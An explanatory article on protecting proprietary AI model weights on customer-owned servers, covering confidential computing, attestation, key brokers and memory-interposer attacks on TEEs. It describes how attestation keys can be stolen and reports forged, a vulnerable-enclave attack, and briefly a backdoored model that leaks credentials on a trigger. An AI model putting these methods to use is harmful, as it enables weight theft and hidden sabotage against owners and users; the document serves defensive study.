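# Security standards and assurance for AI hardware deployed outside controlled facilities

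## AI models on hardware that their owners do not guard

Security assurance for AI hardware means judging whether a machine keeps an AI model confidential from people who can reach the machine. Standards bodies write the requirements, laboratories test products against them, and auditors examine the organisations that run the machines. Banks and governments have long bought certified equipment to protect their cryptographic keys. AI developers now need similar assurance because proprietary models increasingly run in customers' buildings, in vehicles and on handheld devices, where someone other than the model's owner can open the case.

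The main asset to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without having paid for the training. Open-weight models, whose developers publish these files, show roughly what a thief would gain. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a news report on guidance from Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, says that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the developer can no longer rely on safeguards it would otherwise run on its own service. Someone who stole a closed model would be in the same position. Copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

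One option is to run models in purpose-built secure facilities, as the nonprofit research institute RAND proposes in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The design aims at the highest of five security levels, the one meant to stop the most advanced state attackers, and uses hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access narrow the use of such buildings. When the hardware is in a customer's machine room, the customer controls physical access, meaning who can touch, open, probe or remove the machine.

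### Why owners let the weights leave

Some customers cannot send their data to an AI company's cloud, so the model has to run where the data is. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, writes that strict data rules had shut governments and enterprises out of the latest AI. Google now offers them its Gemini models in two forms. In one, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware, an option that was still in preview in April 2026. The other runs on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection (an air gap). Sovereign clouds, which keep computing within one country's jurisdiction, serve a similar demand. Defence sites are stricter still, and Luminary (2026), which sells AI simulation software to engineers, announced an on-premises version for places where public cloud infrastructure is not allowed.

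Other customers could use a cloud but do not trust it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes a large US utility that dropped a planned trial of Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic would not irrevocably promise to retain none of the utility's data. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-source models on its own air-gapped servers. The developer of a closed model loses sales to customers like these unless it allows the weights onto their hardware.

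Another reason to run models on premises is to save money. In Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*, the server maker Dell says that running AI agents on premises costs up to 87% less over two years than paying for cloud access. That figure comes from a hardware seller and concerns open models, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licensed proprietary one. Dell also announced that Gemini would run on its servers at customers' sites and that it was working with SpaceXAI to bring Grok there. Some models may also need to run on the device itself, because a vehicle or a factory controller may need an answer while offline or faster than a distant data centre can return one.

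Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that AI labs are under pressure to hand frontier models to customers who insist on using their own infrastructure. After the handover, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract's restrictions, so the contract protects the weights only weakly.

### One server and four parties

Suppose a developer places an encrypted proprietary model on an eight-GPU server in a customer's own machine room. (GPUs are the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic.) NVIDIA describes a nearly identical case in a reference architecture last updated in June 2026, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. The server sends signed evidence about its hardware and software to a key broker, a service that releases the decryption key only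 after checking that evidence. The server then decrypts the model's weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE. Inference happens on the customer's premises, and NVIDIA notes that the developer sees neither the inputs nor the outputs.

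Four parties have a stake in this server:

- The model owner is the developer. It encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
- The hardware owner is the customer. It houses the machine, updates its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and decides who enters the room.
- The data owner supplies the prompts and wants them kept private. Here it is the same customer, though a hospital that rented space on another firm's server would split the two roles.
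- The chip maker builds the processors and gives them the means to identify themselves.

The hardware's owner pays for the model and wants it to work, but is also better placed than anyone to steal it. The design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of the reference architecture, relies on the operator to launch the software correctly and keep the machine available, so the operator can still shut it down. But the design prevents the operator from accessing the unencrypted weights, the keys and the decrypted memory.

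NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* lists a model provider, a data owner, a platform operator and a supplier of confidential-computing software, but not the company that makes the chips. The other parties have to trust that company because it fuses a private signing key into each GPU, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains. Evidence from the server is reliable only if that key stays secret.

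In a newer variant, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls Confidential Bare Metal, the model owner operates and verifies a dedicated server on someone else's premises. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates the launch to 21 October 2026. The host's administrators no longer help run the machine, but the host still controls physical access to it.

### Routes to theft

The most obvious target is the stored model file. An attacker could copy the disk, remove it from the server or find a copy of the model on a backup. In the example, this yields only encrypted data, so the attacker might then look for the key in the server's own storage or at the key broker.

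An attacker can wait for the server to decrypt the weights. The processors need them in readable form to compute, so a readable copy exists for as long as the model is in service. Without confidential computing, the company that supplies the machine "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI developer's account of its own hosted service. The server must therefore be designed so that the signed evidence covers any component that can reach the plaintext weights, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*.

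A person with physical access can also attack the connections between chips. GPUs that share one model constantly exchange data, as do the main processor and its memory chips. An interposer, a small circuit fitted between a chip and its socket or memory slot, lets an attacker observe or alter these signals. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 boards, which carry up to eight GPUs, can encrypt the links between GPUs, but each of the server's other connections needs its own protection.

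Insiders do not need such equipment. The customer's administrators log in to the host as part of their job, and confidential computing is largely meant to keep the weights from them. On the model owner's side, a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key broker could approve a machine that should fail the check. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against this.

Attackers can tamper with a server through its supply chain, either before installation, as the hardware passes through factories, shippers and integrators, or afterwards through software updates. Tampering can be hard to detect. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model. When they ran the model through a coding tool, it leaked project credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. The attack did not take the model's weights,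 but a serving program with a similar backdoor, running inside the TEE, would have access to them.

NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks, along with side-channel attacks, which infer what a chip is doing from clues such as timing or power use. This gap may be tolerable for a server in a guarded data centre. But the model owner in the running example turned to hardware protection because other people can get at the machine, so the excluded attacks are nearly the whole problem.

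The last route bypasses the hardware. A customer can send the model many questions, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. The new model approximates the original's behaviour but contains none of its weights. No TEE, encrypted link or tamper-resistant case hinders this, because the server is working correctly when it delivers the answers the customer paid for. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* notes that shielding a model from the host also does nothing to limit what a manipulated model does through interfaces it is allowed to use.

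Confidential deployment may even make this kind of copying easier. A developer that serves its model from its own cloud can look for suspicious patterns of queries and close the account. In NVIDIA's design, the developer does not see the queries. It could build a query limit into the software it ships, but NVIDIA places model-server features such as authorisation and guardrails outside the scope of the architecture. The remaining defences are contracts and any protections the developer adds itself, and no hardware certificate covers either.

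### Who has to check the machine

Edge AI models run on or near the device or site where the data arises. According to an account Microsoft published in September 2026, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights in a cloud, but at the edge the customer operates more of these layers and so must verify that they can be trusted.

Microsoft proposes that a verifier check both the machine and the components about to load, including the weights, before anyone releases weights, keys or data. The verifier checks the machine and its software environment through attestation, a signed report by the hardware on its identity and the software it has loaded. It checks the components through provenance, a record of each one's origin and handling. The proposal requires both checks because either the machine or the model can be compromised when the other is sound. It also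 treats a release as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. This is harder at disconnected sites, which may not receive live revocations and have to enforce the rules locally.

Microsoft's shift of duty to the customer suits some risks better than others. A hospital has good reason to check that nobody has tampered with the model it installs. But the customer may itself try to steal the weights, so the model owner has little reason to trust its word that the server is in order. Microsoft allows for this by including publishers who protect their models among the parties that rely on the evidence. NVIDIA goes further and has the model provider, or an authority acting for it, operate the verifier and the key-release service. In the running example, the customer therefore checks the model before installing it, and the developer releases the key only after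 checking the server.

The developer cannot check everything remotely. Microsoft writes, "Physical controls address what measurement cannot see", and the developer has nobody in the machine room to check those controls. It has to rely on people who have examined the product or the organisation that runs it.

### Four kinds of evidence and their scope

Product literature often runs together four things that settle different questions.

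| | The question | Who settles it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | What must a product or organisation do? | A standards body or industry group | Written requirements for a chip that stores keys |
| Certification | Did this version of this product meet the standard? | A recognised body, usually on a laboratory's findings | A certificate for that chip |
| Audit | Does this organisation have the controls it states, and follow them? | An independent auditor | A report on who can enter the machine room |
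| Attestation | Which hardware is this, and what software has it loaded? | The hardware, through a signed report | The evidence that the server sends to the key broker |

Certification and attestation cannot replace each other. A certificate covers a design that a laboratory examined, perhaps years ago, whereas an attestation covers one particular machine and, according to NVIDIA, typically happens once, at startup. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports with valid signatures, and the key broker cannot tell them from real ones. Laboratory testing is needed to assess how hard that extraction would be. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

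Every certificate also has a scope, and most misreadings come from ignoring it. A certificate covers a named version, so new firmware may fall outside it. It covers a defined boundary, so a certificate for a security chip does not cover the memory slots elsewhere on the same board. It also applies only to attackers with certain means, so a product correctly certified against network intruders may still fail against a technician with a soldering iron. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* likewise treats the exact hardware as part of the security claim for the company's own design and has deployers record that hardware for each installation.

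In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a specification for tying model weights to approved machines, along with a suite of 91 checks. Help Net Security notes that the suite runs on synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing every check shows that the code's logic works, but each server still needs its own test to show that it is sound.

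Company-wide audits of a vendor can also be mistaken for evidence about security at its customers' sites. Luminary presents its air-gapped product as an extension of a security foundation that includes SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001:2022, two widely used schemes for examining how an organisation manages security. Good results are a reason to trust Luminary with its own systems, but they are not evidence about who can open a server at a defence contractor's site. The contractor runs that site, so an auditor would have to examine the contractor.

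## How a server proves its state before it receives the weights

The key broker in the running example must decide whether to send a decryption key to a server that nobody on its side can see, and it relies on evidence signed by the server's own chips. The roles in this exchange come from RFC 9334, the remote attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An attester (here, the server) produces evidence about itself, a verifier (an attestation service) checks that evidence against known good values, and a relying party (the key broker) acts on the result.

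OPAQUE's documentation for its gateway software says that one program can be both verifier and relying party. It also notes that a root of trust, the component that all the other checks depend on, cannot itself be attested. In this server the roots of trust are inside the processors, so the developer must trust Intel or AMD, as well as NVIDIA, to keep their chips' signing keys secret.

### From power-on to a confidential virtual machine

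Before anyone switches the server on, the developer builds and signs a guest image, the complete software for one virtual machine, including the operating system, the GPU driver and the program that runs the model. The developer encrypts the weights separately and gives the verifier the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes registering this hash a condition for releasing a production key. Meanwhile, the customer configures the firmware and the host operating system and switches the GPUs into confidential mode.

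At power-on, secure boot makes each stage of the startup software check the signature of the next stage and stop if the signature is missing or revoked. Measured boot hashes each stage and records the result in protected registers, whose values later go into the signed evidence, but it does not stop any stage from running. The customer owns the motherboard and can usually change which signatures it accepts, so secure boot on the host mainly protects the host's owner. The developer can compare the measurements with its own list of expected values.

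The host then starts a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which runs inside the CPU's TEE. Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the CPU encrypts the CVM's memory and blocks access by the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV because SEV-SNP also protects memory against tampering.

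The CPU measures the virtual machine as it launches, so its report can show that the approved image started on a genuine processor with the protections on, but not that the image is free of bugs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, warns that a bug in the code that reads incoming data could let an attacker run programs inside the TEE. The customer in the running example could try to exploit such a bug with any number of malformed prompts, and the server would still pass attestation.

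### Bringing the GPU into the TEE

The CPU's protection does not extend to the GPUs, where the model runs. Each GPU has its own root of trust, built around the signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip. NVIDIA says this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. At startup the GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset.

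The GPU driver inside the CVM next opens a protected session with the GPU using the SPDM protocol. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the messages. They use keys from this exchange for AES-GCM, an encryption method that also detects altered data.

The GPU is not allowed to read the CVM's private memory directly, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The host can read this area but sees only ciphertext. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory, decrypts it and checks it.

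According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each message also uses a 96-bit value called an initialisation vector, which increases with every transfer, so identical blocks of weights look different once encrypted. The sender and receiver keep separate counts. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the receiver has already moved on to the next value, so the authentication tag no longer matches and decryption fails. A value must never repeat under the same key, so the software replaces the key before the 2<sup>96</sup> − 1 available values run out.

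Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and its performance counters, whose readings could reveal what the chip is doing. Technicians administer a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the machine. In confidential mode, that controller can read little more than the GPU's health.

Outsiders can check only part of this design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed it from scattered sources because the GPU's kernel driver module was the only open-source component, and its account of some other components is openly speculative. A later presentation of the research, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reports that the driver encrypts the contents of its calls to the GPU's firmware but leaves data about the message queue readable. This doesn't by itself expose the weights, but it shows that the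 link's encryption covers the bulk data more fully than the communication around it.

### Which links and memories NVIDIA encrypts

How well an eight-GPU server is protected depends heavily on the generation of its GPUs. NVIDIA's Hopper generation includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor. The GPUs on NVIDIA's HGX boards exchange data over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection.

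| Connection | Hopper HGX, eight GPUs | Blackwell HGX, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to its main memory | Encrypted by the CPU's TEE | Encrypted by the CPU's TEE |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or directly on the link |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Direct encryption on the CPU-to-GPU link avoids the extra copying, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it.

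On an eight-GPU Hopper board, data crosses the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted, which is a serious gap for a large model. When several GPUs share a model, NVLink carries mostly intermediate results, but software can also use it to copy weights from one GPU to another. NVIDIA requires signed evidence to cover any component with access to plaintext weights or intermediate results.

Encryption also ends once the data is inside the GPU. Hopper computes on plaintext weights in high-bandwidth memory, in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt that memory because it considers the package out of reach of everyday physical attack tools.

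The later Vera Rubin generation extends the TEE boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 version encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections. A rack is a much larger purchase than the single server in the running example.

An eight-GPU server cannot always run as a single TEE that spans all eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, each with about 96 GB of memory. The server's configuration profile assigns a single GPU to each CVM. According to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver series, GPUs in that mode cannot work together, a limit that the company calls temporary. A model with 397 billion parameters stored at one byte each needs roughly 397 GB for its weights alone, so it would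 not fit on one of these cards. The developer of such a model needs an HGX board and cannot treat the Dell validation as evidence about that board.

### The key broker's decision

The verifier first sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. A program in the CVM collects a CPU report, a GPU report and the measurements of the guest image, all tied to that nonce. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the signed evidence also includes a temporary public key, and the matching private key stays inside the TEE.

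The verifier then works through several checks, and each one supports a narrow conclusion:

- A matching nonce shows that the server produced the evidence after the request, so it is not an old recording. The server's state may still change a minute later.
- A valid signature, with certificates that lead back to the chip maker, shows that someone holding the right key signed the report.
- The revocation check shows that the chip maker has not withdrawn the certificate. It reveals nothing about a compromise that nobody has reported.
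- A match with the reference values shows that the firmware and software are versions on the approved list. The result is only as good as the list.

The developer supplies the reference value for its own guest image, while NVIDIA publishes signed "golden" measurements for its components, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains. Some settings differ between machines, so they are poorly suited to a published list. For its network devices, for instance, NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations.

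Finally, the broker applies the developer's policy. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU states. The broker also confirms the requester's identity before it sends anything.

A server can fail the check without having been tampered with. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognise this change, so genuine GPUs can fail attestation. A customer whose service is down will press the developer to relax the check, but the developer would do better to identify the cause first, because a relaxed check would also let altered machines pass.

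A server can also pass attestation while running software with a known vulnerability. Suppose the developer finds a vulnerability in its guest image and releases a new image. If the old hash remains on the approved list, the customer can start the old image, pass attestation without falsifying anything, and exploit the vulnerability to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Preventing it requires removing the old hash at the broker, because the customer can still run the old image after the new one is installed.

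### From the key to the first answer

If the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that only the CVM can decrypt it, and sends it to the server. The CVM decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them. The inference service then starts accepting prompts.

The weights are therefore readable in two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU, and a serious flaw in either can expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. NVIDIA's reference design instead runs the model server inside the CVM, and the broker releases the key there.

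This encryption slows the server, though apparently not by much. NVIDIA measured the effect by running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight language model, at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 board with Intel TDX and the SGLang serving software. Prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), answers were 1,024 tokens, and between 4 and 256 requests ran at once.

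Confidential mode reduced output per GPU by 2.0% to 7.5% with the shorter prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with the longer ones. The time per output token increased by similar amounts, at most 8.1%. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore one of the better results.

These are NVIDIA's own figures for steady operation, using serving software it had helped optimise for confidential mode. They exclude the time needed to load the model, when all the weights must cross the encrypted link. The published table also omits the delay before the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among the metrics it collected. The reference architecture does not list the B300 as a supported platform, so a buyer following it would be using different hardware. Given these results, speed alone is unlikely to rule out confidential computing for a model like this one, but the figures are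 less useful for predicting how a particular installation will perform.

### What a stolen signing key would allow

In the most damaging failure, the customer extracts the attestation key from a genuine CPU and passes every check. The customer asks the broker for the model key and receives a fresh nonce. The customer then writes a false CPU report containing the nonce, the hash of the approved image and the customer's own public key, and signs the report with the stolen key. A real GPU can supply the remaining evidence.

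A customer who has a copy of a chip's signing key can forge a report with a fresh nonce, a valid certificate and a hash that is on the list. The broker then encrypts the model key with the customer's public key, and the customer decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer. Even a correctly performed signature check doesn't detect the forgery, because it tests only whether the report, signature and public key match mathematically, and they match whether the chip or someone with a copy of its key signed the report.

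In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the theft of attestation keys among the risks inherent in confidential computing, and they ask the service provider to guarantee that the hardware root of trust is sound. That may be reasonable in the cloud. But when the model runs on premises, the service provider is the customer, which did not make the chip and may itself be trying to steal the keys.

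Revocation helps only after somebody discovers the theft. The broker could also accept evidence only from the individual chips in the customer's server, so a key stolen from another machine would not work. This restriction would not help against a key taken from the customer's own server, which the customer can physically access.

Some descriptions of TEEs leave out this dependence on the hardware. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. NVIDIA claims less for its own products in its white paper, which includes protection against basic physical attacks, such as interposers on memory and other connections, but excludes sophisticated ones.

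### Who should control the key broker

Even with sound chips, the weights are only as safe as the service that holds their key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

- A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE.
- A service on the developer's own machine removes the cloud provider from the picture. The developer then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and write attestation checks that contain no mistakes.
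- A service inside the TEE can create the key there and never let it out. This is hard to build, because some virtual-machine TEEs have no lasting storage in which to keep a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels for model weights as requiring this option.

In NVIDIA's workflow, the developer uploads its keys and release policy to a key-management system on the customer's premises. This is in tension with the design paper, which says the assurance fails if anyone but the model owner controls the key service and only software policies protect it. NVIDIA says the model provider controls the key policy while the customer controls the infrastructure, but an administrator with full control of an ordinary server can bypass a policy stored on it. In the running example, the developer should administer the key service itself or keep the keys in hardware designed to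 protect them from the customer's administrators.

The design paper also sets requirements for the guest image. The image must contain no secrets, because it is normally not encrypted. It should be a general-purpose loader that receives the weights later, with as few outside components as possible, because the CVM will run any flawed code they contain.

The customer needs assurance that the image does not leak prompts, and the developer needs assurance that it does not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend source code that all parties can audit and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. Without these, a hash identifies the image but does not show what source code produced it. NVIDIA, by contrast, says the parties do not need unrestricted review of one another's proprietary code, though high-assurance deployments may call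 for source review or evidence of reproducible builds.

The broker should also log every release, and the developer should avoid protecting many copies of a model with one key. The customer already holds the encrypted file and can keep a copy indefinitely. If the key leaks years later, that copy becomes readable even if the developer has since changed the key.

### Machines without a network connection

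The validated Dell server contacts attestation and key services from Fortanix, a security company, over the internet or at the customer's site. An air-gapped machine needs a local substitute for each part of this exchange.

Freshness is the easiest to replace, because a verifier on the local network can issue its own nonces. The customer then houses the verifier as well as the server, so the developer needs assurance that nobody has altered the verifier. A second TEE could provide this, but it would depend on the same kind of chip.

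Revocation is harder to check offline. NVIDIA's reference values for its GPUs must be available whenever attestation takes place, and the company tells air-gapped sites to store them in advance. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps reference values and revocation data on the premises for customers that have an agreement with NVIDIA. But a stored list cannot include a certificate that NVIDIA revoked after the last delivery. If a site receives updates every three months, its verifier could accept a compromised chip for most of that time.

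The developer can give the stored data an expiry date. An earlier date gives a thief less time but makes it more likely that a late delivery will prevent the model from restarting. The verifier needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back to enforce the date.

The server needs a new release of the model key after every restart, because the keys that protect the CVM's and the GPU's memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, and the copy of the model key inside the CVM is lost with them. Firmware updates change the measurements, so the new reference values have to reach the site before anyone installs the update. A developer that wants its model to restart after a power cut at an isolated site must leave a working key service there, which gives the customer one more machine to attack.

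Withdrawing permission is harder still, because a policy change at the broker blocks the next release but does not remove weights from a server that is already running. Attestation typically happens only at startup, so a developer that wants to stop a running model needs software inside the CVM that requires fresh approval at intervals. On an isolated machine, that approval has to come from the local key service.

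### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification from OPAQUE, ties weights to approved machines by setting out the conditions for releasing the decryption key. The developer signs these conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine shows that it meets them. Because the specification is open, the developer need not rely on one vendor's product to define the conditions. OPAQUE released it as a developer preview with a software kit.

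The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. According to Help Net Security, the protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The attestation ties this challenge to a measurement of the program and to a transport key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the model key for that launch. GPU evidence is needed only if the conditions for releasing the key require it, so a developer that leaves it out learns nothing about the chip that will hold the weights.

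OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. These results are some evidence that the protocol works on real hardware and that others can reproduce the software. But they are the company's own, and cloud machines are a poor substitute for a server in the machine room of a customer that may want to steal the model.

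The public test suite is further from that situation. It has 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and they use synthetic certificates from made-up authorities rather than a chip maker. In the accompanying demonstration, the broker and the protected program run in the same ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key.

These checks can pass without a processor measuring or signing anything. They would give the same result on a laptop without a TEE, on a server with confidential mode switched off, or on a server with an interposer under its memory. The suite can help programmers find errors in how a broker handles an expired challenge or a mismatched measurement.

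When testing the customer's own server with real evidence, the developer should also switch off a protection and confirm that the broker withholds the key. NVIDIA's configuration profile for the Dell server has a field for both positive and negative tests, but the four results entered there are all successes: the CVM boots, attestation succeeds, the broker releases a test key, and the model answers requests.

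## What attackers with physical access to a server have achieved

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* that they could steal the signing key of a fully updated Intel server with equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between the two. Anyone with such a key can forge the attestation reports that a key broker relies on.

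Researchers published four attacks of this type on server TEEs between autumn 2025 and September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | TEEs attacked | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX | Theft of attestation keys |
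| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Discards data on its way to memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of a TDX virtual machine, forged attestation |

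### How encrypted memory gives secrets away

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one memory address, and the processor encrypts "yes" as 7F3A and "no" as C219. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory sees 7F3A, C219, 7F3A, 7F3A. Even without the key, they can tell that the first, third and fourth answers were the same. If they supplied the first answer, "yes", they can work out the other three.

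Memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. These servers use AES-XTS or a close relative, which mixes the memory address into the encryption. The same value therefore looks different at another address, so an attacker watching the encrypted data needs a separate dictionary of ciphertexts for each address.

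This is enough to steal a signing key. When a processor signs an attestation report with ECDSA, a common signature method, it picks a secret one-time number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits it looks up an entry in a table that it has just written to memory. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the processor filled the table, then recognised which entries it read back, and so learned *k*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

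*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *z* comes from the signed message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Anyone who knows *k* can solve the equation for *d*, so the researchers needed to watch only one signature.

The same technique would be a poor way to copy a model's weights. An attacker can recognise a value only after seeing its ciphertext at the same address, and cannot predict the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A much better target is a short key that decrypts the weights, or a signing key that the attacker can use to get a broker to send that decryption key.

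Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, meaning the processor cannot detect whether the data it reads back is current. If a program changes a setting from "open" to "locked" and an attacker stops the new value from reaching memory, the old ciphertext remains there and still decrypts correctly to "open".

### Why larger memories got weaker protection

Intel had solved both problems on its desktop chips. In that version of SGX, the encryption changed with every write, so repeated values did not look alike (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The processor can vary the encryption by keeping a counter for each block of memory, but it must also stop an attacker from restoring an old counter along with old data. The chip has no room for so many counters, so most sit in ordinary memory, protected by further layers of counters that the processor must also check.

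Keeping one counter for every 64 bytes is practical for a small protected area. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this stronger protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The number of counters would have grown from about 8 million to 17 billion, and each read or write could have triggered several more. The 512 MB limit would have been too small for a server that has to load a large AI model. Intel has since discontinued the desktop version, partly because of its performance.

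### The DDR4 attacks

WireTap was the simpler of the two attacks on DDR4 servers. Intel describes it as a passive attack that builds a dictionary of predictable data. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the researchers took cryptographic keys directly from memory traffic. They needed direct access to the hardware. Their published target was SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, so WireTap did not by itself show that TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP would fail.

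In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham interfered with memory as well as watching it. Their interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not protect. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack from the KU Leuven team. The new interposer behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses only later, so a check at startup does not detect it.

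KU Leuven says that the module costs less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs limited physical access to the motherboard. On Intel machines, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also compromises SEV-SNP and can corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. The attack affects systems with DDR4 memory, and for a few weeks buyers of newer equipment could still hope that the change to DDR5 had prevented such attacks.

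### TEE.fail

TEE.fail attacked DDR5 machines, including fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. The attacker needs physical access, to install the interposer, and control of the host's operating system, to steer the data of interest past it. The customer in the running example already has both, though a stranger who got into a machine room would struggle to get them.

On an Intel machine, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. SGX and TDX both depend on it. The machine had "UpToDate" status, Intel's label for a platform with current security updates, so a verifier had no warning. With the key, the researchers could sign reports for software running on any computer, with or without a TEE.

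They tested this against working products. On BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, they showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. On Secret, a blockchain network that keeps contracts private, they took a node's own private key from its protected memory, without using the Intel key, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Better protecting only Intel's signing software would therefore leave other secrets in the TEE exposed.

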